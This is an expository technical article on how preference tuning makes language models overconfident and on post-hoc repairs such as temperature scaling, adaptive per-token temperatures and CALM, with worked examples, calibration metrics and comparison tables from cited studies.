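# Repairing the calibration of preference-tuned language models after training

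## Calibration, how it is measured, and what preference tuning does to it

A language model writes an answer by repeatedly assigning probabilities to possible continuations of the text and choosing one. These probabilities can also serve as a measure of confidence, a number from 0 to 1 meant as the probability that the answer is correct. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Calibrated confidence helps people decide which answers to accept and which to check, for instance in medicine or law.

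Language models are often well calibrated after their first and longest stage of training, in which they learn to predict text. Developers then tune them to give the answers people prefer, which tends to make them more confident than their accuracy warrants. Retraining a large model to fix this is expensive, and few users can do it. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to repair calibration after training, but they disagree about where to find the information about uncertainty that tuning has obscured.

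### From logits to a confidence number

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position it computes one raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \ldots, z_K$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \ldots + e^{z_K}}$$

With only two tokens and logits of 2 and 0, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12.

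The base model is the model after pretraining and before any instruction or preference tuning. Developers usually then apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce example answers, followed by preference tuning. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards answers that score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a reward model. It also generates no new answers during training, as *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, points out. Either method produces a tuned model, which papers also call a post-trained, aligned or "instruct" model. A released instruct model has often gone through several methods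 in a row.

For a multiple-choice question, confidence comes from the probabilities of the option letters. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, instruct the model to reply with a single letter, take the probability $\pi(j \mid x)$ that it gives to each letter $j$ after question $x$, and divide by the total for all the letters:

$$\hat{p}_j(x) = \frac{\pi(j \mid x)}{\sum_{j' \in \{A,B,C,D\}} \pi(j' \mid x)}$$

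A softmax over the options alone gives each letter a share of the probability. The letter with the largest share is the model's answer, and that share is its confidence. For example, a model might put a probability of 0.45 on A, 0.30 on the other three letters combined, and the remaining 0.25 on tokens that are not options. It then answers A with a confidence of 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.60.

A free-form answer has many tokens, each with its own probability. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, a paper on taking confidence from the base model, use the mean over the $T$ tokens $y_1, \ldots, y_T$ of the answer as the uncorrected confidence:

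$$c(x, y) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Multiplying the token probabilities would give the probability of that exact wording, which shrinks as answers get longer. Taking the mean reduces the effect of length, but the result is not the probability of any particular event. If five routine tokens in a six-token answer each have a probability of 0.98 and the one name that matters has 0.30, the mean is 0.87, far above the probability of the name.

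Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, separate next-token calibration from semantic calibration. A calibration error means little without knowing which of the two it measures. Next-token calibration concerns the probabilities of individual tokens, which is enough when the whole answer is a single letter. Semantic calibration concerns the meaning of a response, so "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" count as the same answer. To measure it, Nakkiran and colleagues draw 50 responses to each question, group them by final answer (with text matching for most of the mathematics and a second language model elsewhere), and take the largest group's share as the confidence. If 35 of the 50 responses amount to Paris, the semantic confidence is 0.70.

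### Measures of calibration and of discrimination

A reliability diagram shows calibration across the range of confidence. It groups answers into bins by confidence and plots each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. If a model is perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports results on practice questions for the United States medical licensing examination. When GPT-4 gave its answers an average probability of 0.96, 93% of them were right, so the point lies close to the diagonal. At a similar probability, 55% of the answers from its predecessor, GPT-3.5, were right.

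Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by bin size. For $N$ answers in bins $B_1, \ldots, B_M$,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N} \left| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \right|$$

For example, a model might give ten answers at a confidence of 0.9 and get six right, and give another ten at 0.6 and get five right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.3 in the upper bin and 0.1 in the lower one. Each bin holds half of the answers, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.20.

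The choice of bins affects the ECE. Suppose a model gets nine of ten answers right at a confidence of 0.6 and six of ten right at 0.9. With a separate bin for each confidence level, it is underconfident by 0.3 in one bin and overconfident by 0.3 in the other, so the ECE is 0.30. If one wide bin holds all twenty answers, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.75, and the ECE is zero. Very narrow bins inflate the ECE. When every bin holds one answer, its accuracy can only be 0 or 1, so a perfectly calibrated model whose confidences are close to 0.7 has an ECE of about 0.42.

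Tan and colleagues use ten bins of equal width. Nakkiran and colleagues prefer SmoothECE, which replaces the bins with smoothing. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) repeats its comparisons with several variants of ECE and other metrics to check that its findings do not depend on the choice of metric. Small differences in ECE between papers that use different bins deserve little weight.

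The Brier score needs no bins. With $z_i = 1$ for a right answer and $z_i = 0$ for a wrong one, it is the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (c_i - z_i)^2$$

The original example, with six and five right answers, has a Brier score of 0.295. Unlike ECE, the Brier score also depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

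That separation, or discrimination, is a different quality from calibration. Xiao and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that gives each of four options 25% on every question. Its accuracy is 25% and its ECE is zero, yet its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to trust. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half:

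$$\text{AUROC} = P(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

An AUROC of 0.5 means no discrimination and 1 means a perfect ranking. In the example, the 11 right and 9 wrong answers form 99 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 30 of them and the same confidence in 49, so the AUROC is 0.55. Replacing every 0.9 with 0.6 and every 0.6 with 0.5 lowers the ECE from 0.20 to zero and the Brier score from 0.295 to 0.245. The AUROC stays at 0.55 because the order of the answers has not changed.

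Selective prediction puts confidence to use: the system answers only when confidence exceeds a threshold $\tau$ and otherwise abstains. Two quantities describe the outcome, the share of questions that it answers and its accuracy on them:

$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{|\{i : c_i > \tau\}|}{N}, \qquad \text{accuracy}(\tau) = \frac{\sum_{i : c_i > \tau} z_i}{|\{i : c_i > \tau\}|}$$

Before the correction, a threshold of 0.8 keeps half of the twenty answers and raises accuracy from 55% to 60%, well short of the 80% a user would expect. After the correction, the same threshold rejects every answer, as it should, because neither group of answers is 80% reliable.

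### How far tuning moves confidence away from accuracy

Neural networks were overconfident before large language models existed. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that their calibration had worsened even as their classification errors fell. For preference-tuned language models, the usual historical reference is OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which plots GPT-4's calibration before and after post-training. Xiao and colleagues credit the report with first observing that preference tuning worsens calibration.

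Measurements on open models show that the effect can be large. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025), a study of mixing the weights of base and tuned models, compared seven base models with their released instruct versions on MMLU-Pro. This test has ten options per question and covers 14 subject areas.

| Model | ECE, base | ECE, tuned | Accuracy, base (%) | Accuracy, tuned (%) |
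|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.06 | 0.33 | 28.7 | 28.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.04 | 0.47 | 32.1 | 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.45 | 43.6 | 43.1 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.07 | 0.66 | 11.2 | 14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.02 | 0.64 | 27.9 | 29.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.02 | 0.53 | 42.4 | 39.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.04 | 0.48 | 49.4 | 47.8 |

Accuracy changes by at most three percentage points in either direction, so almost all of the change is in confidence. When a model is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its mean confidence minus its accuracy. Assuming this holds for the tuned Gemma-3-12B, its mean confidence on MMLU-Pro is about 93%, while its accuracy is 40%. Hu and colleagues report a similar jump on GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions. There, the mean confidence of the Gemma-3 models rises from around 40% to over 90%. Calibration can worsen even when accuracy improves. On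 BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, tuning raises Gemma-3-12B's accuracy by nine points but also raises its ECE from 0.02 to 0.33.

These magnitudes vary with the experiment and the test set. Xiao and colleagues report an ECE of 0.142 to 0.201 for the preference-tuned models in their experiments. Using mean token probability as the confidence, Tan and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.17 for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA and 0.53 on SQuAD, both question-answering sets.

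The table also does not separate the effects of each training stage, because Hu and colleagues use "instruction tuning" for any alignment-related post-training. Olmo2, a fully open model family, has published checkpoints from each stage. For the 7B version on TriviaQA, Tan and colleagues found an ECE of 0.163 after SFT, 0.196 after DPO and 0.212 after the final stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which are based on checks of correctness, not human preferences. DPO thus added 0.033 to an already considerable error. In the same paper's reliability diagrams, the Olmo2 base model is better calibrated than all three later checkpoints, so preference tuning accounts for only part of the loss of calibration in this model.

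Other comparisons found SFT less harmful to calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues tested the base model Mistral-7B-v0.1, a version with SFT, and a version with SFT followed by DPO. The DPO model was clearly miscalibrated, and the other two were better. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained a Qwen3-4B model with different objectives on identical data and found that SFT produced well-calibrated confidence, while DPO and reinforcement learning degraded it. This isolates the effect of the objective, but it tests the effect of human preferences less directly, because the starting point was already an instruct model and the "rejected" answers were randomly chosen wrong labels or, for the mathematics and trivia sets, empty strings. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), however, interprets earlier work as showing that SFT and RLHF together degrade calibration.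 The staged comparisons agree that DPO leaves calibration worse than SFT does, but they don't establish how much SFT alone harms it.

Nakkiran and colleagues trace the difference to the loss. Pretraining and SFT minimise cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that actually followed. Suppose a model answers a set of two-choice questions with 70% confidence and gets 60% of them right. Its average loss is −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3, or about 0.696, and lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers its loss. They then argue, with partial proofs and experiments, that pretraining does not leave a model whose loss could be reduced by such a simple adjustment.

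Training on a reward pushes a model towards certainty. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a model might choose between one answer that is right 60% of the time and another that is right 40% of the time. When it gives the better answer with probability $q$, its expected reward is $0.6q + 0.4(1 - q)$, which is highest at $q = 1$. RLHF usually includes a penalty for straying far from the starting model, which weakens this push but doesn't remove it.

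Xiao and colleagues describe the same tendency in terms of preferences and call it preference collapse. If $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one, the tuned model tends to satisfy

$$\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_w \mid x) + \pi(y_l \mid x)} > P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)$$

where the right-hand side is the proportion of people who prefer $y_w$. A 70–30 split among annotators might become 95–5 in the model. On their account the effect carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is correct. Evaluation practice may add to the problem. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so that a developer who trains for high scores encourages confident guessing.

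Across more than 650 evaluations, Nakkiran and colleagues found nearly all base models well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. The same models were underconfident when they reasoned step by step through mathematics problems. On the school-level problems of GSM8K, the most frequent final answer was almost always right, but the samples agreed on it only weakly. The proposed explanation is that a model can adjust its confidence during pretraining only where it can predict its own answer, which it cannot do in a long calculation.

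### Post-hoc repair and the access it requires

A post-hoc repair starts from the finished tuned model and does not retrain it under a new objective. It can fit a correction to the model's confidence scores or train a small separate component that reads the model's outputs or internal states. The calibration-aware fine-tuning of Xiao and colleagues is not post-hoc, because it updates the language model itself with a loss that includes calibration error. The method in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) is also not post-hoc, because it optimises calibration parameters jointly with the model's adaptation.

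Weight mixing is a borderline case of a post-hoc method. Hu and colleagues call it post-hoc because it involves no further training. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) presents its own post-hoc method as one that leaves the parameters unmodified, and a definition that required this would exclude mixing. The broader usage is more convenient because mixing is an alternative to the other repairs, but mixing produces a different model, whose answers can change along with its confidence.

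A user who has the model's weights can in principle use any of the methods, including those that combine the tuned model with its base model. Hu et al. and Tan et al. both acknowledge that their methods may not be usable on closed models that are available only through an API.

Access to token probabilities is enough for methods that rescale them. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show that a user who has the probabilities $\pi$ but not the logits $z$ loses nothing when rescaling by a positive factor $\beta$:

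$$\text{Softmax}(\beta z) = \text{Softmax}(\beta \log \pi)$$

The identity requires the probability of every option, but an interface that returns only the few most probable tokens may omit some options. If the interface returns only text, the user can still ask the model to state its confidence, or ask the same question several times and compare the answers.

Researchers look for the lost information in four places. Some rescale or refit the tuned model's own scores, on the view that the information is still there on a distorted scale. Others turn to the base model's probabilities and weights, which they treat as a record of uncertainty from before preference tuning. A third group measures variation between answers, reasoning that when a model is unsure, answers will differ across repeated samples, reworded prompts or related models. A fourth group trains a separate estimator on examples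 of right and wrong answers to predict whether a new answer is correct.

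## Rescaling the model's own probabilities with a temperature

The simplest repair uses nothing but the tuned model's own scores. Its defenders argue that preference tuning stretches the logits without scrambling them. An option that deserved a modest lead over the others now has a large one, but strong leads are still larger than weak ones. If so, the tuned model's output still holds everything that calibrated confidence requires, and a single number can bring it back. That number is the temperature $T$, which divides every logit before the softmax:

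$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If a model assigns logits of 4, 1, 0 and 0 to the four options of a question, the first option has a probability of 0.92 at $T = 1$, which leaves the logits unchanged. At $T = 2.5$ the logits become 1.6, 0.4, 0 and 0, and the first option's probability falls to 0.59. The second option's probability rises from 0.05 to 0.18, and the other two rise from 0.02 to 0.12 each. The model still gives the same answer, but with less confidence.

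In the ideal case, tuning multiplies every logit of the base model by 2.5, and a temperature of 2.5 recovers the base model's probabilities exactly. Real tuning also changes which answer the model ranks as most probable on some questions, and changing the temperature cannot undo that. The argument therefore depends on how close real models come to the ideal case.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, examined a model trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. Its raw probabilities were badly miscalibrated, but dividing the logits by the same temperature, 2.5, largely fixed the problem on three evaluations. The result matched earlier tests of gender bias, in which RLHF models had scored much like an ordinary language model run at a lower temperature.

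This was a quick experiment in a paper mostly about base models. Kadavath and colleagues cautioned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature cannot fix.

### Fitting the temperature

The usual way to find $T$ needs a calibration set of questions with known answers. The user runs the tuned model once on each question $x_i$, keeps the logits, and chooses the temperature that minimises the negative log-likelihood of the correct options $y_i$:

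$$\hat{T} = \arg\min_{T>0} \; -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{y_i}(T \mid x_i)$$

This loss is large when the model is confident and wrong. In the example above, raising the temperature from $T = 1$ to $T = 2.5$ lowers the loss from 4.08 to 2.13 if the third option is correct, but raises it from 0.08 to 0.53 if the first option is correct. The best temperature balances these two effects. Suppose a model answers two-option questions, always favours one option by 2.5 logits, and is right 70% of the time. Its confidence is 0.92 without correction. The loss is lowest at $T = 2.95$, where its confidence equals its accuracy of 0.70.

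Mattei and Loureiro show that fitting the temperature is easy because the loss is convex in $\beta = 1/T$, so a simple one-dimensional search will find the minimum. Fitting only one parameter also carries little risk of overfitting. They trace the idea to the statistician D. R. Cox, who in 1958 used the fitted $\beta$ as a test of calibration. A calibrated model would give a value of 1. A value between 0 and 1 means that the probabilities "vary too much", so a fitted temperature above 1 measures overconfidence.

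The fitted temperature can head toward zero or infinity. If the model answers every calibration question correctly, the loss keeps falling as $T$ approaches zero, which pushes all confidence to 100%. This can easily happen with a small calibration set, and Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1 to prevent it. If confidence is actively misleading, as when a model is 95% confident on two-option questions but right 45% of the time, the loss keeps falling as $T$ grows, so no finite temperature is best. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), a paper on estimating the confidence of AI agents, caps the temperature at 15 for such cases.

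One can also choose the temperature at which average confidence equals accuracy, or the one that minimises ECE. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) minimises ECE for Gemma 3 12B on two-choice questions about latitude and gets a temperature of 3.3. That is not far from the 2.5 of three years earlier, though the model, the task and the fitting criterion all differ.

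### What a single temperature can and cannot change

Because $T$ is positive, dividing by it never changes the order of the options, so the tuned model's answers and accuracy stay the same. Mattei and Loureiro prove several other properties that make the method predictable for a single choice among fixed options.

A higher temperature always means more uncertainty. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is zero when one option has all the probability and highest when the options are equal. Its rate of change is

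$$\frac{dH}{d\beta} = -\beta \, \mathrm{Var}(z)$$

where the variance is that of the logits under the rescaled probabilities. This is never positive, so entropy can only rise as $\beta$ falls and the temperature goes up. For the logits 4, 1, 0 and 0, it rises from 0.36 at $T = 1$ to 1.12 at $T = 2.5$, against a maximum of 1.39 for four options. The same holds for a wide family of other uncertainty measures.

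A second result is that, of all the distributions with a given entropy, the rescaled one is the closest to the original in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The proof requires a single most probable option and some probability on every option. If the tuned model's only fault is that it is too certain, a temperature is the smallest repair by this measure, though Mattei and Loureiro do not claim that this is the only fault.

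More flexible versions of the method can correct more kinds of error, but they can also change the model's answer. Matrix scaling replaces the logits $z$ with $Wz + b$, where $W$ is a full matrix of weights and $b$ a list of shifts. Vector scaling keeps only the diagonal of $W$, so each option has its own multiplier and shift. Either could correct a bias towards the letter A, which a temperature cannot. However, multipliers of 0.5 and 1 would turn logits of 2 and 1.5 into 1 and 1.5, putting the second option ahead of the first. Mattei and Loureiro's third result is a proof that temperature scaling is the only correction of the form $Wz + b$ that never changes the model's answer, so a richer correction that preserves every answer has to be nonlinear. Matrix scaling is also harder to apply to a large vocabulary, because the full matrix for 32,000 tokens has about a billion entries.

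The same properties limit what a temperature can fix. With $K$ options, the confidence in the model's answer cannot fall below $1/K$, so a model that is right less often than chance on some kind of question will stay overconfident on it at any temperature. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026), which asks models yes-or-no questions about whether one variable directly causes another, points out that rescaling cannot help where the wrong label has the higher logit. The answer stays wrong, and its probability stays above one half.

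For text of more than one token, raising the temperature can reduce uncertainty. In practice, software applies the temperature separately at each token, and Mattei and Loureiro construct a two-token language in which doing so has this effect. The first token is 1 with probability 51% and 0 otherwise. The second token is close to a coin flip after a 1 but almost certain after a 0. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the first token 0 more often, which lowers the entropy of the whole text from 1.08 to 1.05. Whether real models behave this way is an open question, and it matters only when the temperature is used to generate answers, not when it only scores answers that the model has already written.

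### Why ordinary text yields a poor temperature

In a multiple-choice test, each answer is a single token, and the calibration set consists of these tokens. A general-purpose assistant has no single test to fit. To reduce the need for fitting to each task, *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a general set of instructions with high-quality written responses. The "correct option" at each position is the next token of the written response.

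Most tokens in a sentence are grammatical words, parts of stock phrases or the second halves of words, which a model predicts easily and with justified confidence. The names, dates and numbers that determine whether an answer is right make up a small part of the text, so they have little influence on a temperature fitted to all of it.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that every token is a choice between two candidates and that the model always favours one by 4 logits, which gives it a confidence of 98.2%. On the 95% of tokens that are routine, the model is right 98.2% of the time. On the 5% that carry facts, it is right 60% of the time. The factual tokens alone would need a temperature of about 9.9. The best temperature for the whole text is 1.23, which lowers the confidence on factual tokens only to 96.3%.

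Xie and colleagues add that the damage RLHF does to calibration varies with the type of token and perhaps with the topic. Any single temperature will therefore be too high for some tokens and too low for others.

### A temperature for every token

Their answer, Adaptive Temperature Scaling, predicts a separate temperature at each position. The language model stays frozen. It reads an instruction and its response, and at each position $i$ it produces the logits $z_i$ and a last hidden state $h_i$, the list of numbers from which it computes those logits. A small added network, the calibration head, reads the hidden states and outputs one number $\tau_i$ for each position. The corrected logits are

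$$q_i = e^{\tau_i} z_i$$

so the temperature at that position is $e^{-\tau_i}$. A $\tau_i$ of −0.92, for example, corresponds to a temperature of 2.5. The exponential keeps the multiplier positive, and all the logits at one position share it, so the ranking of candidate tokens never changes. The correction is nonlinear, because the multiplier itself depends on the input. It thereby escapes the theorem that rules out richer linear corrections.

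The head is a single transformer layer like those in the language model, so it can also take earlier tokens into account. Simpler heads did slightly worse. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, Llama-2-7b-Chat had an ECE of 0.140 with a linear head, 0.132 with a small feed-forward network and 0.125 with the transformer layer.

The training loss depends on whether the model's top token matches the next token $y$ of the written response. With $V$ as the vocabulary and $\alpha$ as a weight between 0 and 1,

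$$\ell = \begin{cases} -(1-\alpha)\log p_y & \text{if the top token is } y \\[4pt] -\dfrac{\alpha}{|V|}\displaystyle\sum_{k \in V} \log p_k & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The first line rewards confidence in the correct token when the model is right, and the second pulls the probabilities towards a uniform distribution over the whole vocabulary when it is wrong.

The second line addresses cases where the ordinary loss falls as the model becomes more confident in a wrong token. Suppose the top token has a logit of 4, the correct token has 3, and a hundred others have 0. Multiplying all the logits by 1.5 raises the correct token's probability from 0.11 to 0.15, so the ordinary loss falls. But it also raises the wrong top token's probability from 0.31 to 0.68. Both gains come from the hundred other tokens. With a uniform target, sharpening the distribution always increases the loss on a wrong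 token.

For free-form questions, Xie and colleagues measure confidence as the mean corrected token probability of an answer generated by the original model. The table gives the resulting ECE on MMLU and two free-response sets, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA.

| Model and test | Uncorrected | One temperature | Vector scaling | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, MMLU | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.324 | 0.125 |
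| Llama-2-7b-Chat, TriviaQA | 0.221 | 0.187 | 0.211 | 0.069 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, TruthfulQA | 0.507 | 0.492 | 0.499 | 0.197 |
| Qwen-7b-Chat, MMLU | 0.141 | 0.093 | 0.144 | 0.050 |
| Qwen-7b-Chat, TriviaQA | 0.272 | 0.269 | 0.252 | 0.254 |
| Qwen-7b-Chat, TruthfulQA | 0.372 | 0.313 | 0.369 | 0.165 |
| Llama-2-13b-Chat, MMLU | 0.228 | 0.175 | 0.246 | 0.092 |
| Llama-2-13b-Chat, TriviaQA | 0.150 | 0.065 | 0.120 | 0.061 |
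| Llama-2-13b-Chat, TruthfulQA | 0.484 | 0.443 | 0.378 | 0.192 |

A single temperature helps a little in most rows, as expected from the argument about easy tokens. Vector scaling makes MMLU worse for all three models. The adaptive method has the lowest error in eight of the nine rows, even though the calibration data was unrelated to the tests. The exception is Qwen-7b-Chat on TriviaQA, which hardly improves. For the 13b model on TriviaQA, a single temperature removes more than half of the error and has a better Brier score than the adaptive method, 0.185 against 0.200. The adaptive method's score there is no better than that of the unscaled model.

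Part of the gain depends on the loss used to train the head. When Xie and colleagues trained the same head with the ordinary cross-entropy loss, the ECE of Llama-2-7b-Chat on MMLU was 0.226. Going from one temperature to many thus reduced the error from 0.270 to 0.226, and changing the loss reduced it further to 0.125. The table has no row for a single temperature fitted with the new loss, so it does not show how much of the second reduction depends on having many temperatures.

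The new loss also has a setting, $\alpha$, that someone must choose. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.6 steadily lowered the ECE on MMLU from 0.197 to 0.113, but Xie and colleagues stayed at 0.5 because higher values began to worsen results on TriviaQA. Test results therefore influenced the strength of the head's correction, even though the head never trained on the test questions.

### Tests on later models

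Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, 2026) compared the same kinds of correction on three instruct models newer than the Llama-2 and first-generation Qwen models, which date from 2023, and reached nearly the opposite result. For each model and dataset, they fitted the corrections on about 60,000 questions. They then had the corrected model answer each test question ten times and measured semantic confidence, the share of those answers that agree in meaning. The table shows the calibration error of that confidence, using bins with equal numbers of answers. Natural Questions, like TriviaQA, asks for facts without supplying a text to look them up in.

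| Model and test | Uncorrected | One temperature | Vector scaling | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 0.184 | 0.049 | 0.078 | 0.084 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | 0.356 | 0.057 | 0.168 | 0.149 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 0.308 | 0.080 | 0.170 | 0.204 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 0.487 | 0.155 | 0.314 | 0.315 |
| Ministral-8B, TriviaQA | 0.175 | 0.064 | 0.109 | 0.152 |
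| Ministral-8B, Natural Questions | 0.300 | 0.055 | 0.112 | 0.139 |

A single temperature performs best in every row, usually by a wide margin. Llama and Qwen were already well calibrated on SQuAD, where the model can read a passage containing the answer, and a temperature slightly increased their error.

Lamb and colleagues attribute the result to filler tokens, which Xie and colleagues also gave as the reason a single temperature fails. An adaptive head can reduce its training loss by fitting the many tokens that carry no meaning, which a single temperature can't do because it applies to the whole answer.

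Differences in fitting data and in measures help reconcile the two papers. Xie and colleagues fitted the temperature on long, general responses, which are mostly filler. Lamb and colleagues fitted it on short factual answers from the same dataset as the test. Most tokens in those answers bear on the answer, so a single temperature does not have to suit filler as well. One measure averages token probabilities within an answer, while the other counts how many of ten answers agree, so in the second case the temperature also affects which answers the model gives. A single temperature seems to be enough when the fitting data resemble the task, but to do little when they are ordinary text.

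Lamb and colleagues also report a puzzling result for a fixed temperature of 0.5, which should make an overconfident model's calibration worse. Qwen-2.5-7B answers about 33% of Natural Questions correctly, so its calibration error of 0.487 at a temperature of 1 can only come from overconfidence. Yet the reported error at 0.5 is lower, at 0.319. The ranking of the fitted methods may well hold whatever the explanation, but the size of the gain over the uncorrected model is less certain.

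Evidence from speculative decoding also casts doubt on per-token temperatures. In this technique, a small draft model proposes tokens and a larger target model accepts or rejects them, so a draft model that matches the target more closely saves time. *Draft Calibration for Speculative Decoding* (2026) found that choosing the ideal temperature at every token would bring a considerable gain. Even an ideal choice between just two temperatures, 0 and 1, captured about 70 to 76% of that gain. But heads trained to predict the temperature from hidden states did no better than one global temperature, and sometimes slightly worse. The goal was to imitate another model rather than to be correct, so the result does not carry over directly, but it shows that a small head can fail to find a useful temperature for each token even when one exists.

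Fitting a single temperature still works on newer models when the decision is a single token and the fitting data match the task. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for language models that moderate content, found every general-purpose model it tested substantially overconfident. One fitted temperature per model reduced ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 across 20 random divisions of the data into fitting and test sets. The fitted temperatures ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama. Models also differed on the questions about causes in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, where higher temperatures clearly improved Gemma-31B but changed little for Qwen2.5-72B, whose error was already low. Users therefore cannot assume that one standard temperature will correct every model.

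### Adapting the model so that a temperature transfers

If the best temperature depends on the task, a general-purpose model is hard to calibrate with a single one. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that the best temperature on validation data typically fails to improve calibration on data from outside that domain. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* goes further and argues against fixed temperatures altogether, for three reasons: one number may be too crude for varied data, a frozen model may have no temperature that suits every task, and fitting to labels may tie the correction to the quirks of one dataset.

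The proposed method, CALM, gives every token in the vocabulary its own temperature and shift, as vector scaling does. It also updates the language model itself, so it is not a post-hoc repair. It maximizes entropy on held-out questions, which requires no labels, instead of minimizing a labelled calibration loss.

Maximising entropy alone would produce a model that is equally unsure of everything, so CALM uses bilevel optimisation, which nests one optimisation problem inside another. The inner problem trains the model to predict correct answers under the current temperatures and shifts. The outer problem adjusts those temperatures and shifts to raise entropy while keeping the inner problem solved. An exact solution would require second derivatives across billions of parameters, so CALM approximates it by taking a few trial training steps, measuring how far the inner loss could still fall,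 and using that gap to constrain the outer problem.

The paper tests CALM on four models tuned with RLHF or DPO. In the shifted condition, every method is fitted on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and tested on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and three other benchmarks. In the matched condition, fitting and testing both use multiple-choice questions. The figures are ECE.

| Model | Uncorrected, shifted | One temperature, shifted | CALM, shifted | One temperature, matched | CALM, matched |
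|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.105 | 0.022 | 0.175 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.038 | 0.029 | 0.038 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.088 | 0.059 | 0.086 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.082 | 0.056 | 0.253 |

With shifted data, a temperature makes two of the four models worse than no correction, and CALM beats it on three. With matched data, the temperature beats CALM on all four models, by a large margin on two, and it takes the least compute of the methods compared. Matched data is the normal case for a user with one task and a thousand labelled questions, although the paper calls it the best case for any method.

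CALM's advantage on shifted data came with a loss of accuracy. Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6% and Llama's from 66.8% to 64.5%, whereas temperature scaling cannot change accuracy. Llama also lost an average of 5.8 points on five general language tests. CALM's results varied noticeably between runs for Llama and Mistral, the two models with the largest gains, so their exact figures are somewhat uncertain. For free-form answers, CALM trained on one trivia set and tested on another lowered the average calibration error from 0.085 to 0.067, but that comparison didn't include a temperature-scaled model.

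### Models that reason before they answer

Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before the final answer, which makes it less clear what a temperature should act on. Once the reasoning has reached "the total is 42", the model gives the token 42 in the final answer a probability close to 1, whether or not the reasoning is sound. Rescaling that probability mostly corrects the model's confidence in copying its own conclusion. *CALIBER* (2026) argues more generally that standard calibration methods suit single answers, while a reasoning model needs a probability that its whole multi-step solution is correct. Its remedy trains the model to state one confidence before reasoning and another afterwards, so it is not a post-hoc repair.

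A stated confidence is a number in the model's text, and a user can rescale it after converting it to log-odds:

$$c' = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T} \ln \frac{c}{1-c}\right)$$

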